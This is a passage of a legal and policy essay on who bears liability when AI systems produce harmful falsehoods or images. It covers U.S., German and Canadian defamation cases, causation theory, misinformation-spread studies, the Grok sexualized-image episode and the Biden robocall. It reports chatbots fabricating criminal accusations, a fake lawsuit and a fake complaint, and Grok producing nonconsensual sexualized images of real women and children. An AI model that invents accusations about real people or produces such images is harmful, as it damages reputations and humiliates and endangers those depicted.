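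A federal judge in California took a similar view in *Bouck v. Meta*, a fraud case. The plaintiffs lost money in a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. They found the scheme through Facebook and Instagram ads that appeared to show well-known financial figures offering tips. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes the tool at the center of the case, Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to produce new versions of an advertiser's text and images. When a Reuters journalist tested it with an ad asking whether people were interested in making 10% weekly returns, the tool returned that line along with new ones, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system."

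On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's defense that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied all the offending content. He wrote that the scammers had inspired the new language, "but that language is still the creation of Meta." The same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, over claims that Meta's algorithms had amplified scam ads. Section 230 applied in that case because the scammers alone had produced the content. Under the two rulings, a company can keep its immunity when it amplifies someone else's falsehood but may lose it when it generates the falsehood itself.

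*Bouck* has limited authority. Seeborg was taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and other courts do not have to follow the decision, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that Seeborg dismissed the case on June 11. The plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the ads. But that argument meant they were suing over Meta's own false statements about securities, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. A defamation plaintiff would not normally face that obstacle. The Delaware ruling gives no further guidance, because Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case.

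If other courts adopt Seeborg's view, an answer that an AI company created would be another provider's information, so a user who posted it unchanged could claim the same immunity as Rosenthal did in *Barrett*. A user whose prompt supplied part of the accusation might count as one of its creators and lose that immunity.

### Warnings and the reasonable reader

Even if the words are the company's, a reader must be able to take them as fact. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, much depended on who that reader was. In May 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist on the board of a gun rights group called the Second Amendment Foundation, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit the foundation had filed. ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link. After more requests, it described a nonexistent lawsuit in which the foundation's founder accused Mark Walters of embezzling its money, and it produced the text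 of a complaint. The ABA Journal reported that Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and that he never published it.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, without a trial, on three independent grounds. One was that the output conveyed no defamatory meaning. A line below the text box warned that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people. AEI, an American think tank, notes that ChatGPT's replies to Riehl also stated that it could not access the internet and had no information about the period when the real complaint was filed. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses." Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's finding that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output without trying to verify it. Cason added that because Riehl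 did not believe the output, it had no defamatory meaning as a matter of law.

One of Cason's reasons concerned what a reasonable person in Riehl's position would have believed, given the warnings and other clues available, and the other concerned what Riehl himself believed. When Google relied on *Walters* in Delaware, Judge Adams dealt with the two reasons separately. Delaware law does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement, only that a recipient would understand it as defamatory. On the reasonable reader, Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew, but Adams had no evidence of which warnings Google had shown to whom and declined to assume that there were any. Adams therefore found *Walters* "inapposite," or not relevant to the motion.

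Walters argued that general warnings should carry little weight. His *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who begins each story by saying that it may not be true. Volokh makes a similar argument in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk*. He reasons that people who repeat an accusation can be liable even if they say they don't believe it, so a milder warning that it may be wrong can hardly be a complete defense. Volokh also cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which cautioned that invented answers can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models.

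In OpenAI's favor, AEI argues that the *Walters* ruling gives AI companies a reason to be open about their products' flaws. OpenAI told the court that responsible users check outputs before using or sharing them. That argument would let a company avoid responsibility by pointing to a precaution it knows many users skip. Goldman, who thought Walters's case was hopeless, observes that such lawsuits are pointless if disclaimers like OpenAI's are always enough.

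The Munich judges were much less persuaded by Google's similar argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. They replied that people are normally responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. They compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. They added that the summaries would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if users had to check every link. But the judges also noted that the summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so the result might be different if the text itself included a clear warning. In Hamburg, Grok had described its statements as based on facts, which the judges thought would lead users to give them more weight.

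A warning should count according to how much readers can learn from it about the specific answer they are reading. Riehl had several specific signs that his answer was wrong. Wolf River's customers had at most a general note behind a "Show more" button, and nothing in it indicated that the lawsuit was invented.

### Fault, and what notice changes

Cason also found no evidence of fault. The judge reasoned that if releasing a model known to invent facts were negligent in itself, even a careful company would be liable for every mistake its model made, which would be strict liability, or liability without fault. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he had none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to prevent errors were "industry-leading," and Walters did not rebut this. Goldman points out that OpenAI is dominant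 enough to more or less set the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may struggle to.

Walters argued that OpenAI acted with actual malice because it knew that it was circulating falsehoods. He pointed to the company's constant warnings to users that ChatGPT made things up, and to a remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he trusted its answers "the least of anybody on Earth." But actual malice must be shown for the particular statement, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.

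A complaint can give a company the knowledge it lacked, and Starbuck says he complained to Google repeatedly. In December 2023 he posted on X about false statements by Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and tagged the company's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him that day. He complained again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had submitted her resignation. Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 AI answers at issue in the lawsuit came after the second letter.

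Judge Adams has not seen the letters. If they listed the accusations that Google's AI later repeated, and reached people who could have stopped it, Starbuck has the kind of evidence that Walters lacked. Complaints made only in general terms would leave him much closer to Walters's position. A public figure must also show actual malice in the particular people responsible for the publication, not just in the company as a whole. It is unclear who those people are when software writes the text. Adams did not rule out the legal department, and thought the question could wait until the parties had exchanged evidence.

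Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI generated a confession of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Like the figure of 2,843,917 users, this confession may be as invented as the chatbot's account of Starbuck's criminal record. Adams called the theory "sensational" but again allowed it as a possibility.

The refusal to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google* decides very little. Walters won the same kind of ruling in January 2024 and lost his case 16 months later. Google had assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output "can be defamatory," and Adams expressly took no position on whether Starbuck's claims were viable. The ruling does let Starbuck demand documents from Google, including any that show how it handled his complaints.

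*Bouck* raises the further possibility that a company could know something through its software. Meta had screened the scam ads automatically before running them, and Judge Seeborg thought a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent, because they were "facially ridiculous." When Meta objected that no human had looked at the ads, he replied that Meta had chosen to use software. Tushnet objects that Meta did not have specific knowledge of the fraud, and that the ruling penalizes it for screening ads automatically when the alternative was not screening them at all. If courts applied the same reasoning to chatbots, a company that scanned its outputs for errors could be worse off than one that did not. This is less likely in cases that require proof of actual malice, because a public figure must prove the state of mind of particular people.

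In Germany, victims who only want the statement to stop do not have to prove fault. The Munich judges considered whether Google had to check a summary only after receiving notice, but did not need to decide because the publishers had complained by email and then through Google's online form. Google first replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, then asked for more information about three weeks later. In the meantime, the publishers said, a search had brought up a very similar summary.

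### When the first reader disbelieves and thousands do not

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a local accountant was convicted of embezzlement. The user has seen the warning about errors and doesn't believe the claim, but posts a screenshot of it with the warning cropped out. Thousands of people believe it, and the accountant loses clients.

The reasoning in *Walters* would still protect the company somewhat, but less than it protected OpenAI. It helps the company most where Cason states that the output had no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it. The company in this example sent its answer to one person, who didn't believe it either. If the answer was therefore never defamatory, there was no original wrong, and the rule on expected repetition cannot make the company liable for what the user did next.

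Cason did not have to consider that result, because Riehl never published the story and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. The ruling also refers to a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position," but the people who saw the screenshot had no warning, no earlier conversation and perhaps no experience of chatbots inventing things. Nothing in *Walters* suggests that they were unreasonable to believe it.

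Under Delaware's approach, a court would ask whether a reasonable person who received the answer would have understood it as a factual accusation, regardless of whether the user believed it. If the chatbot gave a date, a court and the sentence imposed, a general warning about mistakes might well not prevent that reading. The original answer would then be defamatory even though it did no harm by itself, and the lost clients would count as damage from it if the company should have expected somebody to post it. This seems the better approach. Defamation law already holds people liable for repeating stories they don't believe, because the people who hear them may believe them. It would be odd if one skeptical reader could determine whether the company is liable for harm to an accountant whom thousands of others now distrust.

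The company's stronger defense is that it was not at fault. The accountant is probably a private individual and would have to prove only negligence, but the user's decision to crop the screenshot does not make the company more careless. If the company had no earlier notice, the accountant would need evidence that a reasonable company would have prevented the error or limited its effects. The accountant could argue that the company knew people shared screenshots and should have put its warning inside the answer, where it would be harder to crop out. Walters offered no evidence of this kind, so his loss does not show that this argument would fail.

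The user seems easier to hold liable than the company, because posting an accusation that one believes to be false meets the test for actual malice, the most demanding standard of fault in defamation law. But if the answer counts as the company's information, the user can claim immunity under Section 230 for sharing it. In *Barrett*, that immunity covered even people who spread defamation on purpose. The accountant could reply that the user helped create the falsehood by removing the warning, which might have stopped people from believing it. If a court rejected that reply and also followed Cason on the first reader's disbelief, the accountant would have no claim against either the user or the company.

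## When later sharing is foreseeable and when it is the sharer's own act

In December 2025 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because of a false accusation in an AI summary. He sued Google for the summary and for its "foreseeable republication," meaning the harm that followed when other people passed it on. The model produced the accusation when people searched for MacIsaac's name, unlike a fake scandal that a user asks a chatbot to write. He dropped the lawsuit in July 2026, before any court ruled on it.

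### MacIsaac v. Google

MacIsaac was due to play on December 19 at the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. Google's AI Overview falsely described him as a sex offender on the national registry, with convictions that included sexual assault and luring a child over the internet. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reported that Google had blended his biography with that of another man with the same last name, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador. The First Nation canceled the concert and later apologized. It wrote that it had relied on "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search," according to Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*.

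MacIsaac filed his claim in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026. He asked for C$500,000 each in general, aggravated and punitive damages, according to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*. General damages would compensate him for the injury to his reputation, and aggravated damages for any extra distress Google's conduct had caused. He also called the AI Overview defectively designed. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reported his argument that Google should not owe less because software, rather than a human spokesperson, made the accusations.

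MacIsaac based his claim for punitive damages on Google's "cavalier and indifferent" response and alleged that the company had never apologized. That allegation might have caused him trouble at trial. In December he had said that Google had apologized, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025).

Howard Winkler, a Canadian defamation lawyer not involved in the case, hoped it would go to trial. He told the National Post that it was "hard to imagine" Google avoiding the conclusion that it was the publisher, because the AI Overview writes its own summary (*Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup*, 2026). But *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that MacIsaac ended the case on July 29, 2026 with a notice of discontinuance that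 gave no reason.

Reports differ on how the falsehood reached the people who canceled the concert. According to the National Post, MacIsaac alleged in his statement of claim that community members had read the summary and complained. The Globe and Mail wrote that MacIsaac had heard that the leaders themselves read about the convictions online. If the leaders read Google's page themselves, they were its direct audience, and he did not need to rely on republication. If they heard about it from residents, the harm depended on two free choices, the residents' choice to complain and the leaders' choice to cancel. Both accounts could be true, since leaders who received a complaint would probably search for MacIsaac's name.

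### The argument for company responsibility

The case for holding a company responsible when people share its model's falsehoods has four premises:

1. The company did something wrong in producing the output.
2. It should have expected people to share outputs of that kind.
3. The sharers passed on the same falsehood.
4. The sharers' free choice did not break the link between the output and the harm.

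If all four are true, the company is responsible for the harm from sharing as well as for any harm from the original answer. The sharers may be responsible too.

A company accused of wrongdoing can object that even a careful developer's model will sometimes make false statements about people. MacIsaac alleged that Google "knew, or ought to have known, that the AI overview was imperfect," but everyone who runs a language model knows that, and the same broad argument failed in *Walters*. A better reply would identify a precaution that Google should have taken. Confusing two people with similar names was a known type of error by 2025, since Battle had sued Microsoft over such a mistake two years earlier. Software could compare first names, ages and home provinces before attaching a criminal conviction to anyone. Nobody established whether Google ran such a check, or how many errors it would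 have caught.

MacIsaac might have won without proving that Google was at fault. In *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada described defamation as a strict liability tort, although a defendant can escape liability by proving one of several defenses. A plaintiff like MacIsaac therefore has an easier case in Ontario than in the United States, but a judgment in his favor would not necessarily have shown that Google was to blame.

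AI companies build their products for sharing, which weakens another argument Google could have made, that it had no reason to expect sharing because most answers go no further than the person who asked. Some chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation, and Google can show an AI Overview to anyone who types in a name. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that others may ask the same question, so the same false answer can reach many potential sharers. This accusation was also likely to be repeated, because many people who believed that a performer at a community concert was a sex offender would think it wrong to keep quiet. A moral duty to repeat a statement is one of the exceptions in *Speight*.

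Sharers often shorten what they pass on, add comments or leave out warnings, so a company can object that the public read something its model never wrote. MacIsaac recalled a message from the chief that mentioned only his "past criminal convictions," according to Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*. That is much vaguer than a list of sexual offenses, but the damaging part still came from Google's summary. The judges in *McManus* thought it enough that later coverage repeated some of the original sting. The objection is stronger for anything sharers add. If a sharer turns a false report of theft into a false report of murder, the company should answer only for the harm the report of theft would have done.

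### Harm that passes through another person's choice

The last premise is the hardest to defend. Nobody forced the residents to complain or the leaders to cancel, and people usually hold adults responsible for their own decisions. In the classic account of this idea, *Causation in the Law* (1959), the Oxford legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people tracing a harm back to its cause normally stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act that was intended to cause the harm. In one of their examples, a man drops a lighted cigarette in dry bracken. As the flames are dying out, a second man pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. The second man caused the forest fire, although he could not have done it without the first man's cigarette.

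Hart and Honoré's test helps AI companies less than it seems to. Most people who share a false accusation act freely but are not informed, because they do not know it is false. Under the test, they therefore do not break the causal link between the company and the harm, just as a waiter who unknowingly serves a poisoned drink does not replace the poisoner as the cause of death. Only a sharer who knows the accusation is false and wants to do damage clearly breaks the link.

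Even such a sharer's act does not always free the first party from responsibility. Hart and Honoré recognized a separate ground of liability for giving other people the opportunity to do harm. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked for two hours, and a thief came in and stole jewelry. The thief acted freely and knowingly, but the English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was exactly what he should have guarded against. Under a similar rule in section 449 of the American Restatement, another person's act, even a crime, does not remove the defendant's liability if the likelihood of that act is what makes the defendant's conduct negligent.

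The American philosopher Joel Feinberg went further in "Causing Voluntary Actions" (1970), denying that free acts have a special power to cut off the responsibility of people who acted earlier. On this view, the more predictable a later act is, the less it breaks the link between the earlier act and the harm, whether or not it was free. Reposting a shocking claim is highly predictable, so Feinberg's view favors the victim.

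But expecting a harm cannot be enough to make someone responsible for it. A newspaper that accurately reports a criminal trial can expect some reader to harass the defendant's family, but the newspaper did nothing wrong by printing the report, and the harassment is the reader's doing. Feinberg's view therefore supports the case against an AI company only if the output was wrongful to begin with, which is why proving fault matters so much.

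Research in psychology gives some support to Hart and Honoré's account of how people think about causes. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on experiments to argue that two of their principles have a sound empirical basis, namely that people tend to pick out abnormal events as causes and that they tend to pick out human choices. When somebody shares a false AI output, these principles conflict, so two jurors who agree on every fact could still disagree about the cause. The first principle points to the invented conviction, because it is abnormal and sharing is normal behavior. The second points to the sharing, because the sharer chose to do it and nobody chose the invention.

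### Five people who share the same falsehood

Suppose five people ask a chatbot whether a local dentist is any good. It falsely tells each of them that she lost her license for stealing drugs. Assume the company was careless in letting the chatbot give this answer. Each user then shares the claim in a different way.

A father believed the answer and warned a parents' group. He chose to post it, but he would not have done so if he had known it was false, so the company remains responsible under both Hart and Honoré's account and Feinberg's. He may have been careless too, since the licensing board's website would have shown that she still had her license. The people who complained about MacIsaac were probably in a similar position.

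A patient of the dentist knows that the answer is wrong and posts a screenshot to make fun of the chatbot. Her friends read her caption and understand that the accusation is false, so the post does little damage and may even alert the company. But strangers may copy the screenshot without the caption. The patient knew the accusation was false but did not mean to hurt the dentist, so for Hart and Honoré her post does not break the causal link. The company also cannot easily claim that it was surprised, because people have been posting chatbots' mistakes for fun for years. If a stranger believes the accusation and copies it, and patients leave the dentist as a result, the company is still responsible for at least part of that loss.

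The company's defense is strongest when a rival dentist posts the accusation to win patients, knowing it is false. He resembles the man with the petrol, and he could have made up a lie without any help. The chatbot gave him apparent confirmation from an impartial source, and if patients left because of that, the company contributed to the loss. But it would be hard to show that the company should have expected anyone to use an ordinary question about a dentist this way. The answer might change if the accused dentist had already told the company what her rival was doing.

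A fourth user edits the answer before posting it, and responsibility depends on what he changes. If he crops out a general warning about mistakes, he makes the accusation more convincing, but it is still the chatbot's accusation. If the chatbot had instead told him, correctly, that a different dentist with the same last name had lost her license, and he cut the words "a different dentist," he would have created the falsehood himself. The company would have done nothing wrong in that exchange, and the public would not have read what the chatbot wrote.

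The last user is a lawyer who is suing the dentist for a client and pastes the answer into a court filing without checking it. Courts expect lawyers to check what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by it. This lawyer is easier to blame than the father, who had no professional duty to check, but like him, she did not know the accusation was false. Her carelessness alone does not make the filing a new cause in Hart and Honoré's sense.

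In the United States, lawyers generally cannot be liable for defamation over statements in court filings that relate to the case. Under the Restatement, the first speaker is liable for repetition even when the person repeating the statement is protected, so the dentist's only defamation claim might be against the AI company. The judge could still punish the lawyer, and might order her to pay what the dentist spent on answering the false allegation.

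### Expecting some sharing and expecting this share

A company can be almost certain that users will share some of its model's false accusations without knowing which ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a chatbot gives one million answers about named people and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are defamatory. If users share one in 500 of those, about two reach the public. Whether the sharing was foreseeable can therefore depend heavily on whether a court considers one answer or the whole service.

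| Answers about named people | Expected number of defamatory answers | Expected number that users share | Chance that users share at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 20 | Almost 100% |

The last column assumes that the answers are independent. Any one defamatory answer has only a 0.2% chance of being shared, which a court could call too small to satisfy either English formula in *McManus*. Across a million answers, the chance that at least one falsehood is shared is 86%, which is both significant and probable.

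It seems right to judge whether the company took enough care by looking at the whole service, because that is the level at which the company makes its decisions. A bottling company that knows a few bottles in every million will burst cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know which ones. Likewise, it should have been enough for MacIsaac that somebody who read that summary was likely to pass it on. He would not have had to show that Google could foresee a complaint from a particular resident of Sipekne'katik.

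But a prediction about the whole service does not prove that the company was at fault. A telephone company can predict that some callers will slander people tomorrow, and nobody blames it, because it does not create the slander. An AI company's model does create the falsehood, but the victim still has to show what the company should have done about it. To prevent the two shares, the company would have to deal with 1,000 defamatory answers scattered among a million, even though 998 of those 1,000 would never have gone further than the first reader. Some of the 998 could still do harm, for instance if the reader was deciding whether to hire the person, so the effort would not be wasted, but it would take far more work than removing two known falsehoods.

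Assuming independence also makes particular shares look less predictable than they often are. A model that gets a fact wrong for one user may get it wrong for the next, as Starbuck found with Meta AI. Suppose the 1,000 defamatory answers are ten falsehoods about ten people, each given to 100 users. The company should still expect two shares in total, but the chance that at least one user shares a given falsehood is now 18%, compared with 0.2% for a single answer. That is a substantial risk to one identifiable person. Sharing rates will also vary with the content, since people are more likely to post an invented conviction than an invented missed payment.

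### How far AI-generated falsehoods spread

Researchers have mostly studied posts that were already public, so their results cannot replace the invented rate of one in 500. They can, however, compare how far AI-generated falsehoods spread once someone posts them.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) uses data from Community Notes, the system through which X users attach corrections to misleading posts. The researchers collected 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 with at least one note that other users had rated helpful. They then used a language model to identify, from the notes, which posts contained AI-generated material, and it flagged 6,024, or 7.3%.

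On average, the AI-generated posts received 16.9% more reposts and 47.8% more likes than the other misleading posts. Some of that difference could come from who posted them or what they were about, so Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for topic, tone, media type, number of followers and several other features. The gap in reposts barely changed, at 15.9%, but the gap in likes fell to 19.3%. The comparison is only with other misleading posts, so it does not show that AI-generated falsehoods spread further than true posts.

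The study has several limits as evidence about chatbots' mistakes. It is observational, so something the researchers did not measure could explain the difference. Users can only write notes on posts they have seen, which probably leaves out many falsehoods with small audiences. Only 12.6% of the AI-generated posts, or about 760, had no images or videos attached, and some of those linked to media elsewhere. The study also does not separate falsehoods that a model produced without being asked to from those that somebody requested. A fake photograph of a politician's arrest and a conviction invented by a chatbot would both count as AI-generated misinformation, but only the second resembles what happened to MacIsaac.

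Drolsbach and colleagues also had a language model rate how believable each post was. The model put 77% of the AI-generated posts in the lowest category, compared with 62% of the others, and posts with higher ratings tended to receive fewer likes. Human coders mostly agreed with the model when they compared pairs of posts. These findings suggest that many people share AI-generated material because it is funny or striking, as the dentist's patient did. A company therefore can't assume that an implausible output will stay private.

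Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, also used Community Notes, but included notes that did not yet have enough support to appear on X. They collected more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with misleading images or videos, and looked at the 1% of posts with the most likes, reposts and replies each month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common in this top group as among all the image posts. For videos the figure was 1.25. The collection lacks posts that users had deleted. Software categorized the material and agreed with the researchers' labels 87% to 95% of the time.

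The extra attention came more from likes than from reposts and replies, which makes the result weaker evidence of republication. A person who likes a post has not repeated it, although a platform may then show the post to more people. Chrysidis and colleagues also found that AI-generated videos received their first note after a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for real videos with misleading captions. Miscaptioned material was still far more common than AI-generated material, making up 60% of the image posts and 76% of the video posts.

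*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025), a smaller study of Reddit, found a much larger difference, but its methods make the size of that difference hard to trust. It grouped 5,660 posts from five communities into 1,804 "cascades," or sets of posts that shared the same image. Cascades with both misinformation and AI-generated images contained 27 posts on average, compared with 2.6 for those with only misinformation and 5.1 for those with only AI-generated images. Individual posts, however, had an average score from users' votes of 35,567 when they contained misinformation without AI images, and 1,809 when they were AI-generated without misinformation.

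Software labeled these posts, and its judgments about misinformation matched those of human reviewers only 79.5% of the time. Chauhan and colleagues also lacked full records of who had copied whom. Where Reddit did not record a link, they assumed that each post had copied the one immediately before it. In all three groups, the average depth is exactly one less than the average number of posts, which is what that assumption would produce by itself. So the average depth of 26 steps they report for cascades with both features may not mean that a falsehood passed from person to person 26 times.

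Evidence on text is more limited. In an experiment described in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), people rated how much they trusted fake news articles about climate change, gender and vaccines. Overall, they trusted AI-written and human-written articles equally, but they trusted the AI's versions more when the articles opposed vaccines. The experiment supports the idea that false AI text can convince a first reader, but the researchers had requested the falsehoods and did not measure whether anyone would share them.

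The notes that Chrysidis and colleagues collected are the closest thing to a record of people passing on chatbots' answers. Contributors who wanted to show that an image was misleading often cited an AI system, sometimes with a link to a reply from Grok or a shared ChatGPT conversation. Grok accounted for 46.8% of the mentions of particular AI systems in the notes on images, and ChatGPT for 16%. Some of these mentions will only have named the tool that made the image. In the others, users were publicly repeating a chatbot's answer as evidence, in a system meant to correct falsehoods. The counts do not show how many of those answers were wrong.

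## Harmful content that the user asked for

Some harmful outputs exist because a user requested them, such as a fake nude photograph of a classmate or a fake recording of a relative begging for money. The criminal record that Google invented for Ashley MacIsaac was different, because nobody who searched for him had asked for it. The rule on republication fits requested outputs badly. Under that rule, a speaker's responsibility for the spread of a false accusation depends on whether other people were likely to repeat it. When the user supplies the idea, the user looks more like that speaker, and the model looks more like a camera or a printing press.

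The order of events also differs from MacIsaac's case, where the human choices came after the output and Google could argue that an intervening act broke the causal link between it and the harm. When somebody requests a fake image, the deliberate choice comes first, and the company's software then helps to carry it out. Courts often require proof of knowledge or intent before they hold a helper liable for someone else's wrong.

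Content that users ask for often causes harm other than damage to reputation. A sexual image can humiliate a woman even if everybody who sees it knows it's fake. She may then have no false statement of fact to sue over, and a label saying that AI made the picture would do little to help her. A cloned voice can cost its victim money, and accurate instructions for making a weapon can get someone killed. Lawmakers have begun to write rules for such harms directly. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, coded 409 laws and policies on harmful online information and found that recent ones increasingly target specific harms, such as deepfakes and intimate images, while earlier ones relied heavily on broad bans on "false information."

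### The Grok images

In December 2025, xAI let all users of its chatbot, Grok, generate and edit images, according to Virginia's account in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Because Grok also answers people publicly on X, a user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress her.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that several accounts made such requests to Grok under a photograph of her in a fur coat and a hijab. In her complaint, described in Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she says Grok posted pictures of her in lingerie, without her hijab, and with a racial slur on her forehead. She reported the pictures around January 2, 2026, and says X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. People reading the thread could see the requests above the pictures, so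 few can have believed the pictures were real. A defamation claim would therefore not cover most of the harm she alleges.

Two organizations estimated how many sexualized images Grok made. One of them, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days from December 29. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It also found 101 sexualized images of children. At those rates, the 4.6 million images would include about 3 million sexualized ones, about 23,000 of them of children. Because the sample contained so few sexualized images of children, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

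The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. It based the estimate on 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. According to a U.S. House of Representatives document (2026), one AI model identified the images containing women, another classified them as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection by hand.

The two estimates used different methods and are close enough to make the general scale believable. Neither is a count of unlawful images. CCDH's definition included swimwear and underwear as well as nudity, and the group did not examine the prompts or original photographs, or establish who had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. Some of the images probably showed imaginary adults, or users who had edited photographs of themselves.

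On January 8 and 9, the company limited Grok's image generation on X to paying users, which Virginia said "simply made that generation profitable." On January 14, it restricted edits of real people on X, but the standalone Grok app reportedly continued to undress them in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. After these changes, CCDH found that 29% of the sexualized images of children were still online.

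xAI had bought X in 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so all three now belong to one corporate group. The group wrote Grok's instructions, ran the software that made each image, posted the image from Grok's own account and operated the network that showed it to other people. A victim who complained to X was complaining to the owners of the model. The companies remain separate in law, and a plaintiff still has to show what each of them did. But xAI can hardly argue that it had no means of learning how people were using its images. It may not even be able to present Grok as only a tool, since the Hamburg court treated Grok's post about Campact as xAI's own statement.

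### Where the lawsuits and investigations stand

A woman suing as Jane Doe brought a proposed class action in California on January 23, alleging that xAI knew of the danger and chose to profit from it. On September 28 a federal judge refused to pause the case or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The judge did not decide whether xAI is liable. Three more plaintiffs sued in March over sexual images made from photographs of children, and Al-Khatahtbeh filed her own case on November 18. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued in New York, and xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case there.

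On November 23, Virginia and Oregon filed the first lawsuits by American states over Grok's sexual deepfakes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Both rely on consumer protection law and accuse Musk's companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. Each willful violation carries a maximum penalty of $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Consumer protection law is a good basis for these lawsuits because a court can decide whether X made false promises about Grok without first deciding whether Grok or the prompter was the author of a picture.

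X's safety team replied that X and Grok prohibit such images and that users had deliberately got around the safeguards. xAI has also taken that position in court. In July it filed its first lawsuit against a user, a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

Regulators moved faster than the courts. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January, and California, the European Commission and the British regulator Ofcom opened investigations that month.

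### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to save their votes for November. Several unrelated parties were involved in making and delivering the recording.

| Party | Part in the call | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Made the voice-cloning software | Suspended the account behind the recording and faced no penalty |
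| Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans | Made the recording for $150 | New Hampshire did not charge him |
| Steve Kramer, a political consultant | Commissioned the recording and arranged the calls | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him $6 million; a jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025 |
| Lingo Telecom | Carried the calls | Paid $1 million to settle with the FCC |

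The FCC, which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer because the calls displayed somebody else's number. It pursued Lingo because the company had vouched, without checking, for the caller's right to use that number. Both had broken rules about their own conduct, so the FCC did not have to decide who had authored the recording or hold Lingo responsible for Kramer's lie. No comparable rule applied to ElevenLabs.

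ElevenLabs was also much less able than xAI to detect or limit the harm. It could not hear the calls or see who received them, and it did not run the network that carried them. It did have one good opportunity to prevent them, because the president's voice was among the easiest in the world to recognize. Soon afterwards the company started blocking attempts to clone the voices of leading candidates.

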